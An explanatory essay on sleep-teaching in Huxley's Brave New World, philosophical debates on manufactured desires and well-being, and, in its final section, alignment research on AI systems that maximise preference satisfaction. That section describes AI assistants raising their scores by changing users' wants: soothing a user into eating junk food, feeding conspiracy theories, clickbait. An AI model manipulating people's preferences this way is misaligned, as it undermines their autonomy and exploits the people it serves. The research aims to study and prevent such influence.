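# Hypnopaedia in Brave New World: sleep-teaching, contentment and manufactured preferences

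## How sleep-teaching works in the novel

Hypnopaedia, or sleep-teaching, is the practice of playing recorded speech to a sleeping person so that they absorb the words. In *Brave New World* (1932), by the English novelist Aldous Huxley, the government uses it to give children their moral and social training. The story opens in London in the year 632 After Ford, counted from the first Model T car. Ten World Controllers govern a single World State of two billion people and sort everyone into five castes before birth. Alphas, at the top, do the intellectual and administrative work. Below them are Betas, Gammas, Deltas and, at the bottom, Epsilons, who run lifts and labour in foundries. Each caste wears its own colour, and in the three lowest a single fertilised egg can produce up to ninety-six identical people.

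Nearly all of these people want the lives they have. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and "want" and "desire" mean the same thing unless a theory separates them. For example, a girl in a Beta dormitory would rather be a Beta than an Alpha. She will be a Beta all her life, so she gets what she wants, which is preference satisfaction whatever she feels about it. Hers is also a manufactured preference, because someone else deliberately produced it in her to serve their own plan.

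An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options, whether or not anyone intended it. The girl's preference fits this description too, since no other caste is open to her. Elsewhere in the story, a preference can be adaptive or manufactured without being both. Bernard Marx, an Alpha psychologist, visits a fenced reservation in New Mexico where people still live without conditioning. His companion Lenina Crowne asks how they can bear the dirt, and he supposes that after five or six thousand years they must be used to it. Nobody planned that adjustment. In the London nurseries, loudspeakers whisper "I do love flying" and "I love new clothes" to sleeping children. Those wants are manufactured to give the factories customers, and they don't reconcile anyone to limited options.

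### From the Nile to the dormitory

Most of what the novel explains about sleep-teaching comes in chapter II, where the Director of the Central London Hatchery lectures students. He begins with Little Reuben, a child of Polish-speaking parents who left the radio on in his room one evening. While he slept, a London station broadcast George Bernard Shaw lecturing about his own genius. Reuben woke up and repeated the lecture word for word. His parents, who understood none of it, thought he had gone mad and sent for a doctor. The doctor knew English, recognised the lecture and wrote to the medical press. The Director dates the episode to twenty-three years after the first Model T, which makes it 1931, the year Huxley was writing.

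The State first used sleep-teaching officially in the year 214, almost two centuries after Reuben. The Director blames much of the delay on experimenters who wanted to teach facts, and he illustrates their mistake with a boy called Tommy. All night a voice tells Tommy that the Nile is the longest river in Africa and the second longest in the world. At breakfast someone asks him which river is the longest in Africa, and he doesn't know. Given the opening words, he recites the whole sentence, but when asked the question again he still doesn't know, and he eventually bursts into tears. Tommy has memorized the sounds without learning the fact they express, so he can't use the sentence to answer the question.

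The Director concludes that nobody can learn a science without knowing what it is about, and that the experimenters should have started with moral education, which in his view ought never to be rational. Tommy's failure ruins a geography lesson. It does little damage to a moral one, because a slogan only has to come to mind at the right moment and carry some feeling with it. No one will ask the child to derive anything from it. (Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, adds another cause of delay in chapter III: the English Parliament had once banned sleep-teaching in the name of liberty.)

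The students then tiptoe into a dormitory where eighty Beta children are asleep in a row of cots, with a whisper under every pillow. The children have had forty minutes of Elementary Sex and are now on Elementary Class Consciousness. The voice speaks as a Beta child. It says that Alpha children wear grey and work terribly hard because they are so clever, and "I'm really awfully glad I'm a Beta, because I don't work so hard." It calls Gammas stupid, doesn't want to play with Delta children, and says Epsilons are worse still because they can't read or write. The lesson teaches the children contempt for the castes below them. Envy of the caste above is harder to prevent, and the script does this by presenting the Alphas' advantage as a burden.

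The narration describes sleep-teaching as "words without reason". Conditioning without words, by shocks or smells, is crude. It can make a baby recoil from an object, but it can't teach fine distinctions or complicated conduct, so the State also needs words. The Beta lesson even contains the word "because", but a sleeping child can't ask whether Alphas really do work harder, or whether hard work is such a bad thing. By the time she could ask, the lesson is already part of the mind she would use to question it. This delights the Director. He tells the students that the mind that "judges and desires and decides" consists of suggestions from the State, and he bangs a table so hard that he wakes the children.

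### Counting the repetitions

The Director prescribes 120 repetitions of the class lesson, three times a week, for thirty months. That is about 390 sessions and 46,800 repetitions. The script is roughly ninety words long, so at an ordinary speaking pace a session would last a little over an hour, and the full course nearly 500 hours.

Bernard, who specialises in sleep-teaching, does a similar sum when he hears a colleague recite the State's slogan against exclusive love. A hundred repetitions on three nights a week for four years come to 62,400, and he thinks bitterly that this many "make one truth". The novel mentions other schedules in passing, and Bernard mutters several of them when Lenina quotes slogans at him. The totals below assume a year of 52 weeks or 365 nights.

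| Lesson or slogan | Schedule | Total repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary Class Consciousness, for Betas | 120 times, three times a week, for 30 months | about 46,800 |
| "Never put off till to-morrow the fun you can have to-day" | 200 times, twice a week, from age 14 to 16½ | about 52,000 |
| "Every one belongs to every one else" | 100 times, three nights a week, for four years | 62,400 |
| Progress is lovely | 500 times, once a week, from age 13 to 17 | about 104,000 |
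| "Everybody's happy now" | 150 times every night for 12 years | about 657,000 |

These figures are satire, and no character reports testing fewer repetitions. Whether any number of repetitions would work on real sleepers is a separate question. But nobody would need to hear an argument 62,400 times, so within the story the figures show that sleep-teaching works by repetition rather than by giving reasons.

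### The result in adults

Lenina, who inoculates embryos at the Hatchery, shows the training at work in chapter III. She has been seeing one man, Henry Foster, for four months, and her friend Fanny is shocked. Lenina admits that she hasn't felt "very keen on promiscuity lately". Fanny says that one has to make the effort, since every one belongs to every one else. Lenina repeats the slogan slowly, sighs, and agrees to try. Sleep-teaching has given her a sentence that ends the discussion even though she has no appetite for other men just then, and she treats her own inclination as something to correct. Fanny also warns her that the Director would be furious, so some ordinary social pressure backs the slogan.

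In chapter V, as Lenina and Henry fly home from a golf course, she says she supposes Epsilons "don't really mind being Epsilons". Henry agrees, because they don't know what it is like to be anything else. He and Lenina would mind, he says, but they have had different conditioning and started from a different heredity. When Lenina says she is glad she isn't an Epsilon, Henry answers that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. He means this as reassurance, but it also implies that her gladness is no evidence that her life is the better one, because she would report the same gladness in any caste.

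Just before this exchange, Lenina remembers waking one night as a small girl and hearing, for the first time, the whisper that had accompanied all her sleep, which was saying that even Epsilons are useful. She was frightened and lay awake wondering about it for half an hour, until the repetitions soothed her back to sleep. Like Henry, she knows what the State did to her and is still conditioned by it, so the method in the novel does not depend on secrecy.

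Mond sums up the outcome in chapter XVI by saying that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." The State provides easy work, games and sex with very little delay, and a student who once waited nearly four weeks for a girl remembers it as horrible. Training keeps people from wanting what they can't get. The Controllers had earlier tried compulsion, ordering every citizen to consume a yearly quota, but people refused in huge numbers and went back to nature and to books. Eight hundred of them were machine-gunned at Golders Green, and two thousand more were later gassed at the British Museum. The Controllers then decided that force was no good and turned to slower methods, including sleep-teaching.

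### What the other methods do

Sleep-teaching accounts for only part of this contentment, because the Hatchery's staff start conditioning people while they are still embryos in bottles. They give lower-caste embryos less oxygen, which stunts first the brain and then the skeleton, and Foster cheerfully explains that Epsilons don't need human intelligence. They send future tropical workers through cool tunnels where hard X-rays make the cold unpleasant, so that the embryos emerge with a horror of it. Foster says their bodies now thrive on heat, and "our colleagues upstairs will teach them to love it." As his remark suggests, treatment in the bottle determines what people can do and tolerate, and later lessons teach them to approve of it.

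Next, nurses put eight-month-old Deltas on the floor near bright picture books and bowls of roses, wait until the babies are happily playing, then set off sirens and shock them through the floor. After two hundred sessions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The State doesn't want Deltas to read, and it objects to flowers because enjoying them is free. Shocks can produce this kind of aversion, but they can't teach children that Alphas work too hard or that old clothes should be thrown away.

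Soma, a drug that brings euphoria with no hangover, relieves whatever discontent is left. Lower-caste workers collect four half-gramme tablets after each shift and six on Saturdays. The drug changes how people feel but can leave their wants unchanged. In chapter XV John, a young man raised on the reservation, throws a hospital staff's soma ration out of a window to set them free, and 162 Deltas attack him. The police pump soma vapour into the crowd and play a recorded speech about being happy and good. Two minutes later the Deltas are hugging each other. The vapour calmed them before anyone replaced the tablets they wanted.

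Huxley (1958) also separated these roles in *Brave New World Revisited*, his essays on how far his predictions had come true. He wrote that conditioning abolishes free will, soma makes servitude acceptable, and sleep-teaching instils the orthodoxies through repetition.

No character receives sleep-teaching alone, so readers cannot cleanly isolate its effect. It probably matters least for Epsilons, who can hardly picture another life, and much more for Betas, who are bright enough to compare themselves with Alphas and have to be talked out of envy. Alphas come closest to being shaped by the lessons alone, since the Hatchery neither starves them of oxygen nor splits their eggs, though it does give them some conditioning in the bottle. They are also the caste in which the training most visibly fails, which may mean that sleep-teaching is weak without physical damage to reinforce it. But Mond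 says that the State deliberately leaves Alphas capable of some free choice because their work demands it, so the failures could equally reflect a lighter treatment.

### Where the training fails

Bernard is eight centimetres shorter than the Alpha standard, and people gossip that alcohol got into his bottle. Their mockery makes him feel separate, which lets him recognise the slogans as slogans. Hovering over the Channel with Lenina, he wonders what it would be like to be free, "not enslaved by my conditioning." She cries and answers him with sleep-taught phrases. But his resistance is shallow, and he takes four soma tablets that same night. Later, when his connection with John makes him fashionable, he becomes much more satisfied with the social order, and when Mond proposes to exile him, he grovels on the floor.

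Helmholtz Watson is a more serious case. He has every advantage an Alpha can have, and he writes sleep-teaching rhymes for a living, very well. He comes to feel that he has something important to say but no subject worth writing about. When he reads his students a poem about being alone, they report him. Bernard isn't surprised, because the students have had at least a quarter of a million warnings against solitude. Helmholtz had the same upbringing and wrote the poem anyway, but he hasn't shaken off all of his conditioning. When John reads him *Romeo and Juliet*, he laughs helplessly at the idea of parents forcing a daughter to marry.

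Sleep-teaching also fails in smaller ways among orthodox characters. The Director still dreams of a girl he lost on the reservation decades earlier, and the sleep-taught formula about the social body outliving its cells gives him little comfort. Lenina falls for John and wants nobody else, even after trying dozens of other men, and soma helps her only while it lasts.

The largest failure came from a deliberate experiment. Mond says that the Controllers cleared Cyprus in the year 473 and settled it with 22,000 Alphas, who were left to run the island themselves. They worked the land badly and went on strike. Those with menial jobs schemed for better ones, and those with good jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. The settlers had all been conditioned for the top of a hierarchy,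 so nobody wanted the jobs at the bottom. Mond's boast that people never want what they can't get therefore depends on the supply of positions as much as on the training. It also depends on exile, since he sends people who have become too individual to remote islands. He remarks that it is lucky there are so many of them.

### What Huxley meant by it

In his 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley described the book's theme as the effect of science on individual human beings. He argued that government by clubs and firing squads is inefficient, and that an efficient totalitarian state would not have to coerce its people "because they love their servitude." He wrote that its managers would need better techniques of suggestion, starting in infancy; a science of human differences, for assigning each person to the right place; a safer and more pleasant substitute for alcohol; and, in the very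 long run, a system of eugenics. He thought real equivalents of soma, sleep-teaching and the caste system were probably three or four generations away.

On 21 October 1949, Huxley wrote to George Orwell, who had arranged for him to receive a copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a ruling party holds power by surveillance and torture. Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world* reprints the letter in full. Huxley praised the novel but doubted that "boot-on-the-face" rule could go on indefinitely. He believed that within a generation rulers would discover that infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs work better than prisons, and that they could satisfy their lust for power by "suggesting people into loving their servitude".

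The motive Huxley names in the letter is harsher than the one in his foreword, where the rulers of the World State aim at social stability. Mond would say neither motive is the whole story. He tells Helmholtz that he gave up his career in physics to serve other people's happiness, and nothing in the scene suggests he is lying.

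## Whether contented citizens have been harmed or wronged

Even if Mond is sincere, he may have failed the people he means to serve. The State harms a citizen if it makes her life go worse for her, and it wrongs her if it treats her in a way she has a claim against. The two can come apart. A burglar who breaks in, takes nothing and leaves no trace wrongs the householder without obviously harming her. In the Beta girl's case harm is the harder charge to prove, because she gets what she wants. On desire-satisfaction theory, the view that a life goes well for a person to the extent that her desires are satisfied, that is all a good life requires. Critics can turn her into an argument against the theory:

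1. The conditioned citizen's desires are satisfied.
2. If desire satisfaction is all there is to well-being, her life goes well.
3. Her life does not go well.

So desire satisfaction is not all there is to well-being.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 is false of Bernard, and of Lenina once she loves John, so the citizen in the argument has to be an orthodox Beta whose training never fails. Premise 2 only applies the theory to her. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 3, which has little support beyond readers' conviction that something has gone badly wrong for her.

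### Denying that her life goes badly

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the view that it is good for people to get what they actually want, whatever that is. In the simplest version of his theory, every satisfaction of a basic desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustration is bad in itself. The amount of good or bad equals the intensity of the desire, and the well-being in a life is the sum of these amounts. A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, so wanting to switch on a CD player only to hear a band doesn't count. Heathwood also requires the desire to last until its object arrives, so someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, after losing interest, gains nothing.

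Suppose a Beta has a desire to fly, of intensity 8, and a desire to keep away from Deltas, of intensity 6. Satisfying both adds 14 to her well-being, and a frustrated desire of intensity 3 would reduce the total to 11. Where her desires came from makes no difference to the sum.

Heathwood tests this on a desire that advertising creates. He imagines watching infomercials late at night until he wants nothing more than a Flowbee, a vacuum-powered haircutting device. Very likely he will have stopped wanting it by the time it comes, and then it does him no good. If he broke his budget to buy it, he could be worse off overall. But if he is glad of it when it arrives and stays glad, he thinks he is better off for having it. In his view, an objectionable origin isn't enough to make a desire defective, even if that origin is brainwashing. The only sense he can make of calling a brainwashed desire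 inauthentic is that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

Sleep-teaching passes these tests better than the infomercial does. The lessons last for life, the State supplies what they teach people to want, and sleep-teaching also instilled most of the desires that might have conflicted with them. Where a conflict does arise, it doesn't show that the sleep-taught desire is the one at fault. Lenina's sleep-taught promiscuity conflicts with her love for John, but she could end the conflict just as well by ceasing to love him.

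Heathwood can still explain why readers recoil. They care about virtue, dignity and achievement as well as well-being, and a life can rank high on one of these and low on the others. He thinks one can consistently say that a man who contentedly spends his life on degrading pleasures is well off and add, "I would not wish this life upon anyone." The orthodox Beta could be well off and pitiable in the same way.

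This position is consistent, but it gives the Controllers a justification for sleep-teaching. Heathwood remarks that someone who will be stuck with Muzak and mashed potatoes whatever he wants is probably better off keeping his taste for them. Mond reasons in the same way about caste. Once the Hatchery has fixed a girl's place as a Beta, the theory implies that teaching her to love it benefits her, and that leaving her free to envy Alphas would hurt her. Heathwood could answer that the State also fixed her place, and might have given her a life in which she satisfied stronger desires. That is true, but her complaint would then be about her job, while most readers object to the sleep-teaching itself.

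### Counting only autonomous or informed desires

A defender of the theory can instead stop counting some desires, so that premise 1 no longer holds for the desires that matter. Wayne Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), holds that welfare consists in authentic happiness, which requires a person's satisfaction with her life to be informed and autonomous. The same conditions can apply to desires. Richard Arneson once measured welfare by the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning.

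Information does little to change these preferences. An adult could check whether Alphas really work terribly hard, but Lenina and Henry already know that the State conditioned them, and they are glad all the same. A preference that rests on a mistake can change when a person learns the facts. The dormitory lesson, however, attaches a feeling to a caste, and that feeling may persist whatever the person learns.

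Autonomy seems more promising at first, but it is hard to identify a moment when the girl lost hers. A government that brainwashed an adult would override what she already wanted, whereas the nurseries start with infants, who have no preferences about caste to override. The test also can't be whether she chose her desires herself, because nobody could pass it. As Garnett (2015) explains in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, people choose on the basis of desires and values they already have, so everyone's choices eventually trace back to some desires or values they did not choose.

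The best reply is that autonomy depends on a person's history. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a number of philosophers deny that someone's current state of mind settles whether she is autonomous. Two women with identical minds could therefore differ in autonomy if someone else had controlled how one of them came to think as she does. Garnett's test is whether the influence subjects her to a foreign will. It doesn't if she can understand what the influencer is trying to do and would not reject it if she knew. But her acceptance doesn't count if it comes from the same kind of subjection. An infant can't understand the purpose of the recordings. The adult Lenina understands and accepts it, but the recordings taught her to accept it.

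This explains what went wrong in the nursery without appealing to an earlier self. But a strict filter excludes too many desires to be a good measure of well-being. Sleep-teaching gave the adult Beta nearly all of hers. If none of those desires counts, the State would take nothing from her by cancelling her golf, separating her from her friends and sending her to a foundry, which is plainly false. A milder filter would give her desires less weight rather than none, but someone would have to decide how much less.

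### Counting only desires for things worth wanting

One can also discount a desire because of its object. *The Desire Machine* reaches this view by reversing the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an experience machine, which simulates any experience a person wants. Most people think that plugging in would not be good for them, which is a problem for hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well. Desire-satisfaction theory avoids this problem, because someone in the machine who wants to write a great novel only seems to write one. The desire machine instead uses minor neurosurgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. Her desires are then really satisfied, so desire-satisfaction theory implies that she should go in.

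The paper argues that the theory reaches this conclusion by small steps. People's desires change throughout their lives, sometimes for the better. If we judge a change by the desires a person had before it, nearly every change looks like a mistake, even a child's giving up the wish to be an astronaut. If we judge by the desires she has afterwards, it is better to acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Wanting to do woodworking is then better than wanting to go to Mars, and it is best to want whatever is already the case. The argument is even shorter for infants, because they have no earlier desires about caste. We can judge the lesson only by their later desires, and by those it was a complete success.

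Sleep-teaching is weaker than the desire machine. People who leave the machine approve even of the world's injustices, and they become lethargic because they never want anything to change. Sleep-taught Betas still go to work and want next season's clothes, so the State has to keep producing goods as well as playing the lessons.

To deal with the machine case, the paper treats desire as an attitude that can be fitting or unfitting, like fear or belief. Fear is fitting when its object could harm the person, belief when it is true, and desire when its object is worth wanting. A person's well-being is then the sum of their satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. If intensity counts as it does for Heathwood, each satisfied desire contributes its intensity multiplied by a weight, say between 0 and 1. If the Beta's desire to fly has a weight of 0.5 and her desire to avoid Deltas has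 a weight of 0, her total falls from 14 to 4. Suppose John has a single satisfied desire, to read Shakespeare, with intensity 7 and weight 0.9. His total is 6.3, so he is better off than she is, although the unweighted sum made her twice as well off as him.

The paper concedes that this gives up pure subjectivism, since something besides a person's own desires now helps determine how well she is doing. It limits the concession by letting the standard vary between individuals, so it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner. This makes it harder to object to what the Hatchery does. If what is fitting for someone depends on what he is like, and oxygen starvation has left an Epsilon able to do little except run a lift, then running a lift may be just the thing for him to want, because the Controllers have manufactured the person along with the preference. The weighted sum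 does better with Betas, who could have learned to want more. For Epsilons, the objection has to be to the damage done to them in the bottle.

### Power over what people want

One can argue that the State wrongs the citizen by dominating her, whether or not her life goes well. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) describes how domination can work without visible conflict. Political scientists had looked for power by recording who won open disputes, and their critics added grievances that officials kept off the agenda. Neither method would detect power in the Beta dormitory, where nobody has a dispute or a grievance. Lukes argues that the "supreme exercise of power" is to get people to have the desires one wants them to have. He adds that this also happens outside *Brave New World*, though less completely, through control of information, the mass media and socialisation.

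But Lukes does not separate wrong from harm as clearly as this reply requires. He defines power over someone as affecting her contrary to her interests, so he has to say what a contented person's interests are. He says her real interests are what she would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, independently of whoever holds power over her. He cites women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, described by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose members soon stopped thinking that traditions of deference were good.

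Critics whom Lukes quotes doubt that anyone can apply this test. An observer has to decide how much of the power must be removed, how to rule out pressure from a third party, and why choices made under those conditions deserve special authority. If the imagined upbringing is different enough, the person choosing may not be the same person. The women in Andhra Pradesh could compare two stages of their own lives, but a girl who never heard the loudspeaker would have grown up into someone else. Removing the rulers later doesn't help, because the conditioning remains. The Alphas on Cyprus governed themselves but were still conditioned, so their plea for the Controllers' return doesn't show what they would have chosen otherwise. Lukes replies that there is no single correct list of real interests, and that investigators must justify the account that suits what they are trying to explain. That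 may be enough for a social scientist, but it makes the girl's complaint depend on who is investigating it.

Another way to describe the wrong is as manipulation, roughly influence that bypasses or misuses a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* groups their proposals into influence that bypasses reason, trickery that induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging is a problem for the first definition because its targets notice it and can think about it, and peer pressure is a problem for the second because it need not involve a trick. Sleep-teaching is easier to classify because it literally bypasses reason, and the contempt for Epsilons that it teaches is a plausible example of a faulty emotion. On most of these definitions, an act can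 be manipulative even if it leaves its target better off, as when a doctor frightens a patient into a useful operation.

Huxley made a simpler objection in *Brave New World Revisited*, while discussing prisoners in Tulare County, California, who had volunteered to hear moral homilies through their pillows. He objected to "the principle of sleep-teaching by governmental agencies", though not to the homilies themselves. People often abuse power, he argued, so a democratic society should give it to officials only in limited amounts and for limited periods, and any law that tempts them to abuse it is a bad one. Accepting this argument doesn't require identifying citizens' real interests. It applies even if Mond is sincere, because his successors will inherit the sleep-teaching system. But it concerns how much power institutions should have, and doesn't settle whether a contented citizen under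 a kind Controller has been harmed or wronged.

Garnett thinks the contented citizen has grounds to complain that she has been harmed. He holds that enough independence from other people's control is itself part of a flourishing life, and he lists the characters of *Brave New World*, along with slaves and cult members, among people whose lives go badly because they are too subject to the wills of others. If he is right, premise 3 is true because the citizens are dominated. This view is probably the closest to what most readers feel. Heathwood could still reply that independence, like dignity, is something people care about besides well-being, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

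### Sleep-teaching and ordinary upbringing

All these charges are too broad if they also apply to parents and teachers, who deliberately shape what children want without asking permission. Garnett admits that a parent who instils an aversion to throwing food at the table controls the child's behaviour far into the future. Robert Dahl, one of the political scientists Lukes criticises, wrote that schools had subjected almost the entire adult population to some degree of indoctrination.

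Garnett's answer is that control comes in degrees. He compares two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High instils beliefs and values as a rigid system that new evidence can't shake. Enlightened College teaches its material provisionally, and trains pupils to criticise what they have learned and to want to do so. How far either school subjects its pupils to its will depends on how strongly they would reject the influence, how much it raises the chance that they act as intended, and how specific the intention is. A teacher who wants pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true controls them less than one who wants them to believe a fixed list. The Beta lesson is extreme on the last two counts, since the State has particular sentences in mind and plays them 46,800 times to make sure. (Unpredictability isn't valuable in itself. Garnett notes that a teacher who implanted a device that produced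 random beliefs would free her pupils from her will and ruin their lives.)

On this account, what matters most is whether a child can later revise what she learned, so rival influences matter too. An ordinary child meets grandparents, friends and books that contradict her parents, whereas the World State has abolished parents and locked away the old books. Even without recordings, a strict sect that keeps its children from outsiders and punishes doubt is closer to the sleep-teaching dormitory than to Enlightened College.

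Other differences are less decisive. Parents offer reasons, but they can't offer many to a two-year-old, and reasons don't guarantee good faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case devised by Moti Gorin, in which James stands to inherit a fortune from Jacques and knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives him rational arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself, as James had hoped. James seems to have manipulated Jacques even though he used only reasons.

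Openness distinguishes the State's training from that of parents even less. The State doesn't hide its lessons, while plenty of parents never explain their methods. It matters more whose ends the training serves, since the State needs contented Betas whether or not contentment is good for them. But some parents also want an heir for the farm, and Mond would say he acts for the citizens' happiness. A kinder motive wouldn't make the girl any more able to question the lesson. Consent makes a clearer difference. Garnett points out that a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to a foreign will, and the same would be true of an adult who chose her own bedtime recording.

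Conditioned people also appear in the debate about free will. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and responsibly even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Robert Kane argues against this using *Walden Two* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose managers condition children's wants. Garnett discusses a purer case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana, a supremely intelligent being, assembles a zygote so that thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, will deliberate rationally and do exactly what she planned. If Ernie isn't free, it seems that nobody is, since natural causes determine everyone else just as completely. Garnett answers that Ernie lacks a freedom other people have, because he is subject to Diana's will and natural causes have no will. He allows that Ernie may still deserve praise or blame. By the same reasoning,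 Lenina could be responsible for how she treats Epsilons even though the State taught her to look down on them.

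## Why an AI told to satisfy preferences may change them

In Huxley's novel, the Controllers condition children deliberately. An AI system could come to do something similar without anyone having planned it. Designers often give a system a preference-satisfaction target, which scores it by how far people get what they want. The system can raise its score by changing the world to fit people's wants or by changing their wants to fit what the world already supplies, and a gain from either counts the same.

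*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known formulation that the machine's objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It calls any such attempt futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives an example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about health raised satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she keeps eating fast food and ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her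 when she made the original request.

### Wants that the system can change

Researchers usually model decisions like the assistant's as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives each outcome a number. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The reward function represents what the person wants and stays fixed.

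Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which cover anything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ when the system takes action a.
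- Rθ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ.

Because θ′ depends on a, the system's action can change the reward function as well as the world. In the Beta dormitory, s would include the job a girl will do, and θ would include her opinion of it. The whisper under her pillow is an action that changes only θ.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave open which reward function should score each step in their model. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to choose whether to judge by the person's earlier preferences or their later ones. Lukes and Garnett both discuss *Brave New World*, while Carroll and colleagues use invented users such as Alice, whose cases share only the structure of Huxley's.

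### Two plans for a child

Suppose a system looks after a child for ten periods. Under Plan A, it assigns her work she already likes, worth 3 a period. Under Plan B, it spends the first period on sleep lessons, worth 0, and then assigns her different work for the other nine. She would rate that work at −2 a period with her original preferences and at +4 after the conditioning.

| Wants used for scoring | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
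|---|---|---|---|
| Her wants at each moment | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 + 9 × 4 = 36 | B |
| Her final wants | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 + 9 × 4 = 36 | B |
| Her initial wants | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 + 9 × (−2) = −18 | A |
| Her present wants, looking one period ahead | 3 | 0 | A |

The first row resembles Heathwood's sum, which counts a desire only while it lasts. Carroll and colleagues say it is also close to what many recommender systems do, because these systems count each click as the user makes it. They compare the second row to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a response after it may already have influenced them.

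Plan B's advantage grows with time. Over H periods, Plan A scores 3H and Plan B scores 4(H − 1), so they tie at four periods and B scores higher over five or more. If the lessons raised her rating only to 3.1, B would still score higher over 32 periods or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward after the influence is higher than the best average available without it, a system that scores outcomes by her wants at each moment will favour the influence once it plans far enough ahead.

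Keeping systems short-sighted would not always prevent them from changing preferences. If the child enjoyed the sleep lessons themselves and rated them at 5, a system looking one period ahead would choose them at once. Clickbait works this way, because it gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

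The numbers in the table stay the same if the child learns to read instead of having sleep lessons. She spends the first period learning her letters, which is worth 0 to her, and then works in a library. She would originally have rated that work at −2, because books meant nothing to her, but once she can read she rates it at +4. The two scores that rule out conditioning therefore also rule out education, and the other two allow both. The cases differ in how her wants change and what she can do afterwards, which the scores don't measure.

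Carroll and colleagues reach the same result with two examples of their own. Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 a step, or leave him alone, which he rates at 10. Once he comes to believe the theories, he rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, but many people would want the system to nudge her and leave him alone. No formula that uses only these numbers can produce both results. The researchers accept that a fuller description would, in principle, include whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all of that information from people.

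### Eight ways of scoring

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, four of which are in the table above. A fifth judges plans by the wants the person would have had if the system had never acted. A sixth, stricter notion scores each moment by the wants she has then, but permits only plans that let her wants develop as they would have anyway. If the child's wants would otherwise have stayed the same, Plan A is best under both. A seventh lets the designer declare one set of wants correct, so the best plan depends on which set the designer picks.

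The last, called ParetoUD, requires a plan to do at least as well as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. It then discards any plan that another permitted plan beats on some of those functions and equals on the rest. Suppose inaction scores 0 whatever the child wants. Plan B fails because her initial wants give it −18. Plan A passes only if the conditioned child wouldn't dislike its work. If the sleep lessons would have taught her to rate that work at −1, Plan A scores −10 by those wants and fails too. The system must then do nothing, even though Plan A offers a job she likes and she will never have the wants that rule it out.

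Carroll and colleagues find that all eight have flaws. Some invite influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that they often permit only inaction. As a safeguard, scoring by initial wants protects only the wants a person has when the scoring starts. If engineers install the system after the sleep lessons, it has an incentive to keep the girl away from any book that might change her mind. If they install it at her birth, she has no wants about work for it to use. Scoring by initial wants also doesn't reliably prevent change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his initial wants makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

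The paper still offers grounds for cautious optimism. People help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it, so an AI assistant might also behave acceptably even if nobody can define the optimal policy.

### Proposed repairs

Franklin and colleagues would consult two further kinds of preference. Meta-preferences concern which preferences to have, as when someone with racist instincts wishes she didn't have them. Preference-change preferences concern how preferences form, as when someone objects to subliminal techniques because they leave her unable to understand why she wants what she wants. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable on this account. That separates the sleep lessons from reading, at least for a child who has some say in learning to read. In the worked example, Plan A wins if an objection to being taught asleep lowers Plan B's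 score by more than 6 points. The reading plan loses no points for this reason.

But someone still has to hold the objection. A toddler has no opinion about sleep-teaching, and the adult Lenina tolerates it because of the lessons themselves. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone has to weigh the two.

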